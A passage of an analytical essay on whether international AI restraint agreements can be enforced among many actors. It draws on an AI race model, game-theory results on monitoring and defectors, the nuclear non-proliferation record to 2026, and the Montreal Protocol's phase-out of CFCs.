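A good agreement can also fail for the same reason. If a treaty takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, the most pessimistic signatory can block it, and each additional signatory makes a mistaken refusal more likely. A treaty that takes effect after, for example, two-thirds have ratified it would avoid this but leave some capable actors outside.

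### How numbers affect a race

The number of actors may also affect how carefully they build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winning team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

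A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

The answer depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) until it reaches zero. Armstrong and colleagues derive longer formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

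| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Adding teams then increases the risk, whatever they know about capability. When μ is 5, dropping precautions helps a team much less, and the risks are lower. Adding teams still increases the risk if everyone's capability is public, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

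In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more information never makes the teams safer than complete ignorance does. This is a problem for enforcing restraint through inspections, because inspectors who count a rival's chips also reveal how close that rival is. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. Their model also includes no agreement, so inspections in it cannot serve their purpose of letting each side slow down knowing that the other has too.

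The model is best read as describing what happens once restraint has failed. It is very simple, assuming that the first AI determines the outcome, that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and that nobody can catch up or change course. It gives some reason to prefer fewer competitors and about as much reason to reduce hostility between them. With two teams, μ at 1 and nobody's capability known, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

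### Watching many actors at once

Many restraints have to survive some cheating, and the difficulty for these is keeping cheating rare. Sugaya and Wolitzky ask how much the parties need to know about one another to do so.

Suppose the only information is an alarm that sounds whenever anyone breaks the rule. If nobody ever breaks it by accident, the alarm can support cooperation in a group of any size, because the first cheat sets it off. But if each of 500 actors has a 1% chance of an accidental breach in each period, the alarm sounds in 99% of periods. A deliberate breach barely raises that chance, so the threat of punishing everyone when the alarm sounds deters nobody.

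Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version of this. Let N be the number of players and C the most that the public information can reveal about what the players individually did. Let δ be the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's, so that 1 − δ measures impatience. Cooperation is impossible when the information per player, C/N, is small relative to 1 − δ, and the players on average then do roughly what gives them the highest short-run payoff. If the parties publish a fixed amount of information and their number grows from 9 to 500, their impatience must fall to about 1/55 of its earlier level to keep the ratio the same.

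How the parties collect and use the information matters at least as much. Random audits, which reveal exactly what a few players did, come close to the best that any system with the same amount of information can achieve. The remaining gap is a factor of the logarithm of the number of players, about 6 for 500 players. Punishing everyone when the group's total crosses a threshold does far worse, because one player's choice rarely changes whether the total crosses it. This kind of punishment works only if the players' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group.

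An AI agreement with 500 parties would therefore do better to inspect 25 random data centres and penalise the owners of any that broke the rules than to estimate the world's total computing from electricity use and suspend the agreement if the estimate looked too high. This agrees with the earlier finding that selective punishment holds up better than suspending cooperation.

Inspectors may not have to watch everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller who could cheat on quality and buyers who have no reason to cheat. Information about the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. If 200 governments sign a restraint and only ten of them could break it, enforcement depends on how well the others can watch those ten.

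All this helps much less when a single breach is enough to defeat the restraint. Audits deter by threatening a later penalty, but the harm may be done by the time auditors find a model whose weights are already public. The theorems also concern average behaviour among players who sometimes err. A restraint that cannot survive one error needs something that physically prevents the breach, such as control over the necessary chips.

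### Actors who never cooperate

Enforcement through patience and good audits still depends on everyone responding to incentives. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) add players who always defect, whatever the consequences, and find that cooperation can then collapse in large groups even if the remaining players are very patient and can see everything anyone does.

Cooperation collapses because rational players can imitate bad apples. Suppose each of 500 players has a 1% chance of being a bad apple. The average number is five, but four or six is also common. If a rational player copies the bad apples, the group looks the same as one with an additional bad apple. The others can't abandon cooperation whenever there are six or more defectors, because over a third of such groups would have that many by chance. The imitator therefore goes unpunished, and since every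 rational player can reason this way, nearly all of them defect.

This version of the result assumes that players are anonymous, so nobody can aim a punishment at a particular player, but governments are not anonymous. Sugaya and Wolitzky let players identify one another in a later paper, *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023). They find that cooperation still fails if a defector always ends up better off than the average member of the group, but can survive if the others can push a defector below that average. Voluntary payments to contributors are not enough, because bad apples won't pay them and rational players then copy the bad apples. Compulsory fines on non-contributors can work.

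Their example of players who help one another in pairs comes closest to AI. Helping costs the helper C, gives the partner B, and gives every other player a side benefit X. If X is more than half of B − C, a few bad apples ruin cooperation in a large group. If X is less than that, patient players who can see one another's actions can keep cooperating. With B at 5 and C at 1, for instance, the threshold for X is 2.

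Parties to an AI restraint can deny a violator trade, chips and access to permitted models, but not safety from dangerous AI. By analogy with Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, a restraint among many actors could tolerate a few that would violate it regardless, if the parties gained a good deal from one another that they could refuse to a cheat. It would struggle if almost all the gain came from the general safety. The analogy is loose, because Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that all players are alike and their impossibility results concern very large groups. An agreement among ten governments is much too small for the imitation argument to apply fully.

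They also describe an exception that might matter for the largest powers. Rewards can persuade a large group to contribute if the actors who pay them are known to be reliable, or if one of those actors is rich enough. A few rich governments might thus buy the compliance of many smaller ones, provided nobody doubts they will keep paying.

A single-breach restraint fails if even one capable actor is willing to violate it, whether or not others follow. The parties then have to remove that actor's capability or limit the damage it can do.

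### When a lead or a defence is enough

Supporters of restraint can reply that a successful breach need not be a disaster. The violator may be small or late, and the law-abiding actors may have better models and strong defences.

Let h be the chance that a successful breach does serious harm before anyone contains it. If n actors each have a yearly chance q of a successful breach, and all these chances are independent, the chance of serious harm in a year is 1 − (1 − qh)^n. With 500 actors and q at 1%, the yearly chance of at least one breach is 99%, but the chance of serious harm is only about 5% if h is 1%, and 39% if h is 10%. A good defence can therefore lower the risk as much as a large reduction in the number of capable actors. But its failures are unlikely to be independent, since a weakness that lets one violator through will probably let others through.

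Whether h is small depends first on the kind of harm. If a violator trains a model to find flaws in software, law-abiding actors with a better model may have already found and repaired the same flaws. A lead of a year or two could then make the violator's model nearly useless for attack. But if the violator's model helps someone release a pathogen, a better model in other hands does not reduce the danger unless it has been used to prepare vaccines, detectors and protective equipment in time.

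The law-abiding actors' lead also has to last, and strict restraint tends to erode it. If they stop improving their models while the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a violator with a tenth of their computing power would match them in about two years. The reply is therefore stronger for agreements that slow progress than for those that halt it, and stronger still if the parties use the delay to build defences.

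A large lead can make the leader more careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety. Additional actors make a lead more valuable but also harder to keep. The average lead in the model is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the range of capabilities and n is the number of teams, so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.

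Finally, someone has to notice the breach while it can still be undone. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder for reversible actions, though they warn that harm may occur before anyone sees the problem. Even a small violator can cause harm that is hard to reverse. In 1859 the Australian grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Published model weights can be copied and spread in much the same way, and a single hobbyist can release them as widely as a government can.

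## Nuclear weapons, with few holders and a high cost of entry

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Many more states have been able to build a bomb, and all of them count as capable actors, though people who credit nuclear restraint to the small number of actors usually count only these nine.

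### Armed states, able states and states that stopped

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can get it by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build bombs between 1939 and 2012, but only ten acquired arsenals. Those ten are today's nine nuclear states and South Africa, which dismantled its six warheads in 1989. *Atomic Ambiguity* counts thirteen states that have ever had nuclear weapons, presumably adding Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up.

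Fewer states have the means today. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, lists significant enrichment or reprocessing plants in 15 states: the nine nuclear-armed states plus Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Argentina's plant showed no sign of production, Japan's were idle or unfinished, and bombing has since wrecked Iran's. Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands are therefore the only unarmed states left with working plants.

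Looser definitions give much larger numbers. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) quotes a Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build one within several months. The count depends on whether a state must have a working plant or only the skill to build one.

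States that began weapons programmes and stopped are the hardest to count, because governments seldom announce either step. There are at least six. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had active programmes around 1968, and Iraq, Libya and Syria later ran illicit ones. Some chose to stop, while others lost their facilities to bombs or inspectors. Including Sweden, Canada and Australia, which seriously considered nuclear weapons, would bring the count to nine or more.

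### Why entry is expensive

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. About seven atoms in every thousand are the lighter uranium-235, which can. The two behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by weight, usually by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges.

Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5% uranium-235. To reach that level from a thousand atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 860 of the 993 heavier atoms. It has to remove about 988 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the sorting that a bomb requires.

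The other route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Operators then have to extract the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive.

Either way, a state needs industrial plants. The American project that built the first bombs cost about $2 billion at the time, most of it spent on making fissile material. Construction can also take decades. Japan began building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and, after repeated delays, plans to open it in 2027. A government in a hurry can build much faster. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first one later that year, in 1949.

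Large plants are hard to hide, but a weapons programme does not need a large one. Pakistan's military enrichment plant at Kahuta has less than 1% of the capacity of the Dutch civilian plant at Almelo. Iraq concealed a weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War. Outsiders can also know that a programme exists without knowing how much it has produced. Friess and colleagues report that outside estimates of North Korea's highly enriched uranium range from 300 to 1,700 kilograms.

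IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's stocks at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity, roughly what one bomb might need, so the uranium alone would be enough for tens of thousands of weapons. But Russia and the United States own about 94% of that uranium, so almost everyone else would have to make their own.

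The expense has not stopped poor countries that wanted the bomb badly enough. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, said his people would eat grass or leaves to get one. Pakistan and North Korea both went on to build nuclear weapons. High costs probably do more to deter governments that are only mildly interested.

### Who enforces the restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, dates from 1968 and now has 191 parties. States that had already tested weapons promised not to share the technology, and the others promised not to acquire weapons. The armed states also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but set no deadline. The treaty was weak at first because France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

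The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects what its members declare and cannot impose conditions that a state has not accepted. After its inspectors missed Iraq's programme, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives them more information and better access, and 140 states have accepted it. The agency also helps members with reactors and radiotherapy. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Robichaud said this help is the main reason most states like the agency.

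After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a "trigger list" of goods that they would export only under inspection. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA's 35-member board can refer it to the Security Council, which has authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. In extreme cases, states have used force, as Israel did against reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

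Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States protected allies in Europe and Asia that had none of their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Groups of neighbours also reassured one another by creating nuclear-weapon-free zones, beginning with a 1967 treaty that all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed.

This enforcement is distributed, but very unevenly. During the Cold War, two superpowers each policed their own side. They could punish a violator by withholding trade, protection or technical help, so unlike the countries in Barrett's model, they did not have to break the restraint themselves.

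### Kennedy's forecast and what happened

In March 1963, when four states had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. At the end of the 1970s, six states had arsenals, and India had tested a single device.

Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study, described in Asterisk, by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. China and Israel had weapons by 1973, and India and South Africa built them later. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight, also built weapons, though both were much poorer than Sweden or Germany.

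Many others shared McNamara's view. A review of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make a bomb had made one. The ability to build nuclear weapons did spread, as forecasters expected, but they wrongly assumed that states with that ability would build them.

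### Did small numbers make enforcement possible?

There is a good case that nuclear restraint was easier to enforce because few countries could build a bomb. Of roughly 195 countries, only 31 ever developed that capacity, which left few programmes to watch. Exporters could also list the necessary equipment because it was specialised. Israel bombed one reactor in Iraq and another in Syria, but no government could have bombed reactors in fifty countries at once.

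Evidence also suggests that enforcement kept the number small. Of the 31 capable states, 21 never built weapons, though most would have them by now if expense alone had limited the spread. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten other countries with the potential and incentives to follow. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons.

The cost of entry is partly a result of enforcement. According to *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, South Korea has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, and its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States makes them harder to acquire. South Korea builds its own reactors and warships, so centrifuges are probably within its means.

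Alliance guarantees seem to have mattered too, though there were exceptions. Of the four states on McNamara's list that never built nuclear weapons, three (Australia, Germany and Japan) had American protection. India, Israel and South Africa, which did build them, had no comparable guarantee. But Sweden gave up its plans without being in an alliance, and Britain and France built weapons despite being in NATO.

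Robichaud argues that the vast majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them, and that the norm against these weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. The forecasts by Kennedy and the CIA are therefore a poor measure of what enforcement achieved. If they overestimated how many governments wanted nuclear weapons, some of the spread that enforcers seem to have prevented would never have happened.

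Going from 195 countries to 31 capable ones cuts the number by a factor of about six, and going from 31 to ten arsenals cuts it by a further factor of three. If the first step roughly reflects cost and the second reflects choice and enforcement, cost limited the number of arsenals more. This probably overstates the role of cost, since supplier controls and American pressure kept some states out of the 31, and others never tried to become capable.

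The first premise of the argument from numbers is about half right. High costs kept the number of capable states in the dozens, and enforcement and lack of interest kept most of those from building weapons. The precedent gives some hope for AI restraint among thirty capable governments, but it is much weaker evidence about restraint among thousands of companies and individuals.

### Khan, North Korea and Iran

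Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a centrifuge contractor in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took designs back to Pakistan. He became a leading figure in the country's weapons programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One seller outside the agreed controls lowered the cost of entry for three governments. Oye expected embargoes to fail in this way.

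The effect had limits, because customers still needed uranium, buildings and trained engineers. Libya bought equipment but never got an enrichment plant running, and it gave up its programme in 2003 after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. A stolen centrifuge design saves years of research, but its holder must still build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product.

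North Korea shows that enforcement can fail even against a single, known violator. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that the country had secretly extracted plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, first tested a weapon in 2006, and has now carried out six tests. SIPRI estimates that it has around 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Sanctions did not dissuade a government willing to let its people go hungry, and an attack would have risked a war within artillery range of Seoul.

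The wider restraint survived North Korea's first nuclear test. In the twenty years since, neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb. Nuclear non-proliferation therefore does not fail after a single breach. A tenth nuclear state would be dangerous, but its neighbours would not have to build their own weapons, and the threat of retaliation might stop it using its weapons.

Iran is a harder case because inspectors could closely follow the growth of its stock of highly enriched uranium but could not stop it. A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium beyond 3.67%. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The IAEA estimated that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium grew from 123.5 kilograms in February 2024 to 274.8 a year later, and to about 440 by June 2025.

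Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that the missing uranium could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

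Iran also has an enrichment plant that nobody outside the country has inspected. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, writes that the agency still cannot confirm where the plant is.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. That is some evidence that force worked, though the agency's inspectors cannot enter the plants to check. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would get no access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had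 been met.

The strikes reduced Iran's ability to make new material, but inspectors lost track of the material it already had. An enforcer who can bomb a plant may not know what its owner moved out beforehand. Some other governments may conclude from the attacks that approaching a bomb is dangerous, and others that Iran's mistake was to stop short of one, since North Korea built one and has not been bombed.

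### The position in December 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the NPT Review Conference, which is held every five years, ended without agreement on a final document for the third time in a row.

The main dispute was over a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States blamed Iran for the failure to reach consensus, while Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points to American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme. The conference president then sought a smaller agreement on procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*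 (2026).

The conference works by consensus among 191 parties, so a few governments can block any text. Failure to agree on one is therefore weak evidence that the restraint itself is failing, although the president had called a third failure disastrous for the treaty. No new state acquired nuclear weapons after the two earlier failures. The treaty's obligations remain in force, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

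Doubts about American protection are more worrying, because that protection helped persuade several capable states not to arm. In its yearbook summary, SIPRI (2026) finds that American guarantees are becoming less credible. Germany and other European states have shown interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain. The broadcaster DW reports that policy has also changed drastically in Finland and Sweden, which used to champion disarmament. These European debates are mostly about relying on another country's weapons for protection, so they need not increase the number of nuclear powers.

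The number of states capable of building nuclear weapons could grow for commercial reasons. Russia has more than 40% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering building their own enrichment plants in case supplies fail. Such a plant would bring a country closer to being able to build a bomb, even if it had no intention of doing so.

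### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is that both depend on a scarce physical input. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training a model to enriching uranium, with advanced chips as the material that outsiders can count and control. AI inputs may be even easier to control, since each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes selling large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports.

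Chips are also harder to stockpile usefully than highly enriched uranium. Britain stopped making the uranium for weapons in 1962 and still has about 22 tonnes available for that use. A company that cannot buy new chips, however, falls behind within a few years. This only hurts an actor that wants to stay at the frontier, because old chips can still reach a fixed level of capability.

The parallel between uranium and chips has a serious weakness. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, so inspectors have been able to use much the same threshold for decades. A limit on chips would need regular tightening, because the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

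Another difference from AI is the line between civil and military nuclear programmes, though it is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The NPT allows civilian enrichment, and making reactor fuel involves much of the enrichment needed for a bomb. But an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is. No such measurement separates a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons, because the same model may do both.

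Nuclear rules also had time to improve. Robichaud takes comfort from how a weak regime grew stronger over about three decades, helped by shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. Hiroshima had already shown what the rules were meant to prevent. AI has had no comparable disaster, and if dangerous capabilities keep getting cheaper as quickly as they have so far, a regime that takes thirty years to mature will probably be too late.

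The NPT has restrained states without nuclear weapons far more than states that have them. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 57,000 nuclear weapons, although each had only one main rival to watch. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knows of no case in which major powers agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and had no military substitute for. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that an agreement could keep newcomers away from dangerous AI than that it could stop the leaders from building it.

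## CFCs, with few producers and a ban on trade with outsiders

The leading makers of CFCs agreed to stop producing them and did so, while the states with nuclear weapons have kept theirs. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the treaty with ending 99% of the world's production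 of these substances.

### Makers and users

Few firms made CFCs. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 manufacturers around the time the ozone hole became known. Nineteen companies had formed a research panel after the American firm DuPont invited the world's manufacturers to a meeting in 1972. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, according to GESDA. At least ten countries had producers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Mexico, India and China. The United States accounted for about a third of both production and consumption.

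CFC users included almost anyone who owned a refrigerator or bought hairspray, or hundreds of millions of households. In 1987, cosmetic and similar sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each substance does. Electronics factories, restaurants, armies and garages also used these substances.

The number of firms making CFCs is a poor guide to how many could have made them. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes the gases as cheap, safe and easy to produce. A country needed a chemical industry, but nothing like a uranium enrichment plant, so the number of capable states was probably well above ten. Few actors had started making the gases when the rules arrived, but more could probably have broken those rules than the argument from numbers assumes.

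### How the treaty works

The original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used to put out fires. Each industrial country had to limit its consumption of CFCs to the 1986 level from mid-1989, to 80% of that level from mid-1993, and to 50% from mid-1998. Similar limits applied to production, with a small extra allowance for supplying developing countries.

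The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 40, its consumption is 70 tonnes. A government can work this out from factory and customs records without checking how residents use the gas. From 1993 a country could no longer subtract what it exported to non-members. If 15 of those 40 tonnes went to a non-member, the country's consumption would count as 85 tonnes, so sales to outsiders used up the exporter's own allowance.

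Members also had to stop buying the gases from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. The amended rule, in UNEP's *Article 4*, also bans exports to non-members. Another ban covered imports of products containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it kept to the limits anyway, so they mainly threatened countries that wanted to keep using CFCs.

Governments had also planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that experts judged this impractical. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot easily tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them.

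Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the gases per person a year could delay every cut by ten years, as long as they stayed below that figure. The limit was generous, since it allowed a country of a billion people to use 300,000 tonnes a year, about two-thirds of what DuPont thought the whole world was releasing in 1972. In 1990 the members added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching for poorer ones. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its committee, and decisions put to a vote need a majority of each group.

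The members can tighten the rules in two ways. An amendment, which can add new substances, binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment, which changes the timetable for substances already on the list, needs a two-thirds vote and then binds every member, including those who voted against it. Adjustments turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996. Amendments added other solvents, the pesticide methyl bromide and, in 2016, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in some uses and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

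The treaty could take effect once eleven members accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no single small country could delay it. Forty-five states and the European Economic Community signed within the year allowed. By 2009 every country had ratified it.

### Why the producers gave way

Having few producers made agreement easier. When DuPont accepted a phase-out, the rest of the industry could follow, and governments had only a few factories to watch. But the industry had been concentrated for years without supporting restraint. After Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two were Soviet agents. By 1987, what the producers expected to gain or lose had changed.

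Substitutes are part of the explanation, but not all of them were ready in advance. DuPont found other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but DeSombre writes that it stopped looking for further substitutes around 1980. It started again in 1986, when international rules looked likely. That year an industry association said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. By 1988 DuPont and the telephone company AT&T were announcing competitive substitutes.

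The restraint on CFCs did much to produce the substitutes that helped make it possible. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies had little reason to develop them until the treaty guaranteed customers. In the United States, a tax on CFCs made the substitutes more attractive. By the mid-1990s, it had roughly tripled the price of many ozone-depleting substances.

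Producers expected to gain from the switch. American companies thought strict domestic rules were coming anyway and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, told GESDA that the leading Western firms also faced growing competition from producers in Mexico, India, China and South Africa, who would find it harder to change over. The gain may have been smaller than the firms hoped. By 2017 only about 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to HFCs, according to Andersen and colleagues. For most of the rest, users adopted other technologies, reduced leaks or did without.

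Large customers also sped up the phase-out. Car makers jointly promised to adopt a new refrigerant before it was on sale, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants for it. In Thailand, 80% or 90% of solvent use was in export goods made by multinational companies, which pledged to stop using the solvents there within a year of stopping at home. The treaty did not regulate users directly, but some of them were big enough to change the market by themselves.

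The benefits of restraint were also unusually large. Barrett writes that ozone loss would have caused substantial damage, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, while replacing the gases cost only a modest amount. In Barrett's earlier model, a country holds back even if nobody else does when its own benefit from restraint exceeds its cost. Several industrial countries seem to have been in that position. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans without a treaty.

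This probably wasn't true of every industrial country. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union at first opposed international controls. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, also explains the American position by costs and benefits. He contrasts how easily the United States accepted the ozone treaty with its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In a published reply, Daniel Magraw objects that the two problems are too different for this comparison and that governments may act for other reasons.

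### The ban and the fund

For countries that would not have acted alone, the treaty combined a threat with a payment. The threat was exclusion through a trade ban, which Barrett notes members never had to impose. Outsiders could see that members had a reason to impose the ban, because it would have stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

The ban worked best on countries that imported their CFCs. DeSombre points out that China and India could make their own, and that if enough producers had stayed outside, they could have formed a rival trading bloc and supplied everyone else who refused to join. One estimate had China and India using a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. Neither signed in 1987, but China joined as soon as the members had agreed on the fund, and India followed in 1992. Frank Biermann, another expert who spoke to GESDA, says it is still unclear whether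 the fund or the ban did more. The ban may have done more to persuade importers, and the fund more to persuade producers.

The small number of producers probably mattered most. Nearly all the large producers were in the treaty from the start, so a country that stayed out had few places to buy CFCs. Jehn observes in a June 2026 blog post that the pressure to join grew as more producing countries joined. If fifty countries had been exporting CFCs in 1987, the threat of a trade ban would have been much weaker, and the fund might have needed far more money.

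The number of governments explains less of the Montreal Protocol's success. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for 38 countries, fewer than had signed the Montreal Protocol in its first year, and it worked much worse. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. The country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could demand a looser limit for the next period before agreeing to take part.

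Methyl bromide is another partial test. The treaty had the same fund and a similar trade ban for this substance, but American farmers, who used it to sterilise soil, did not want to switch, and their lobbying delayed its phase-out for years. Jehn adds that it later proved fairly easy to replace.

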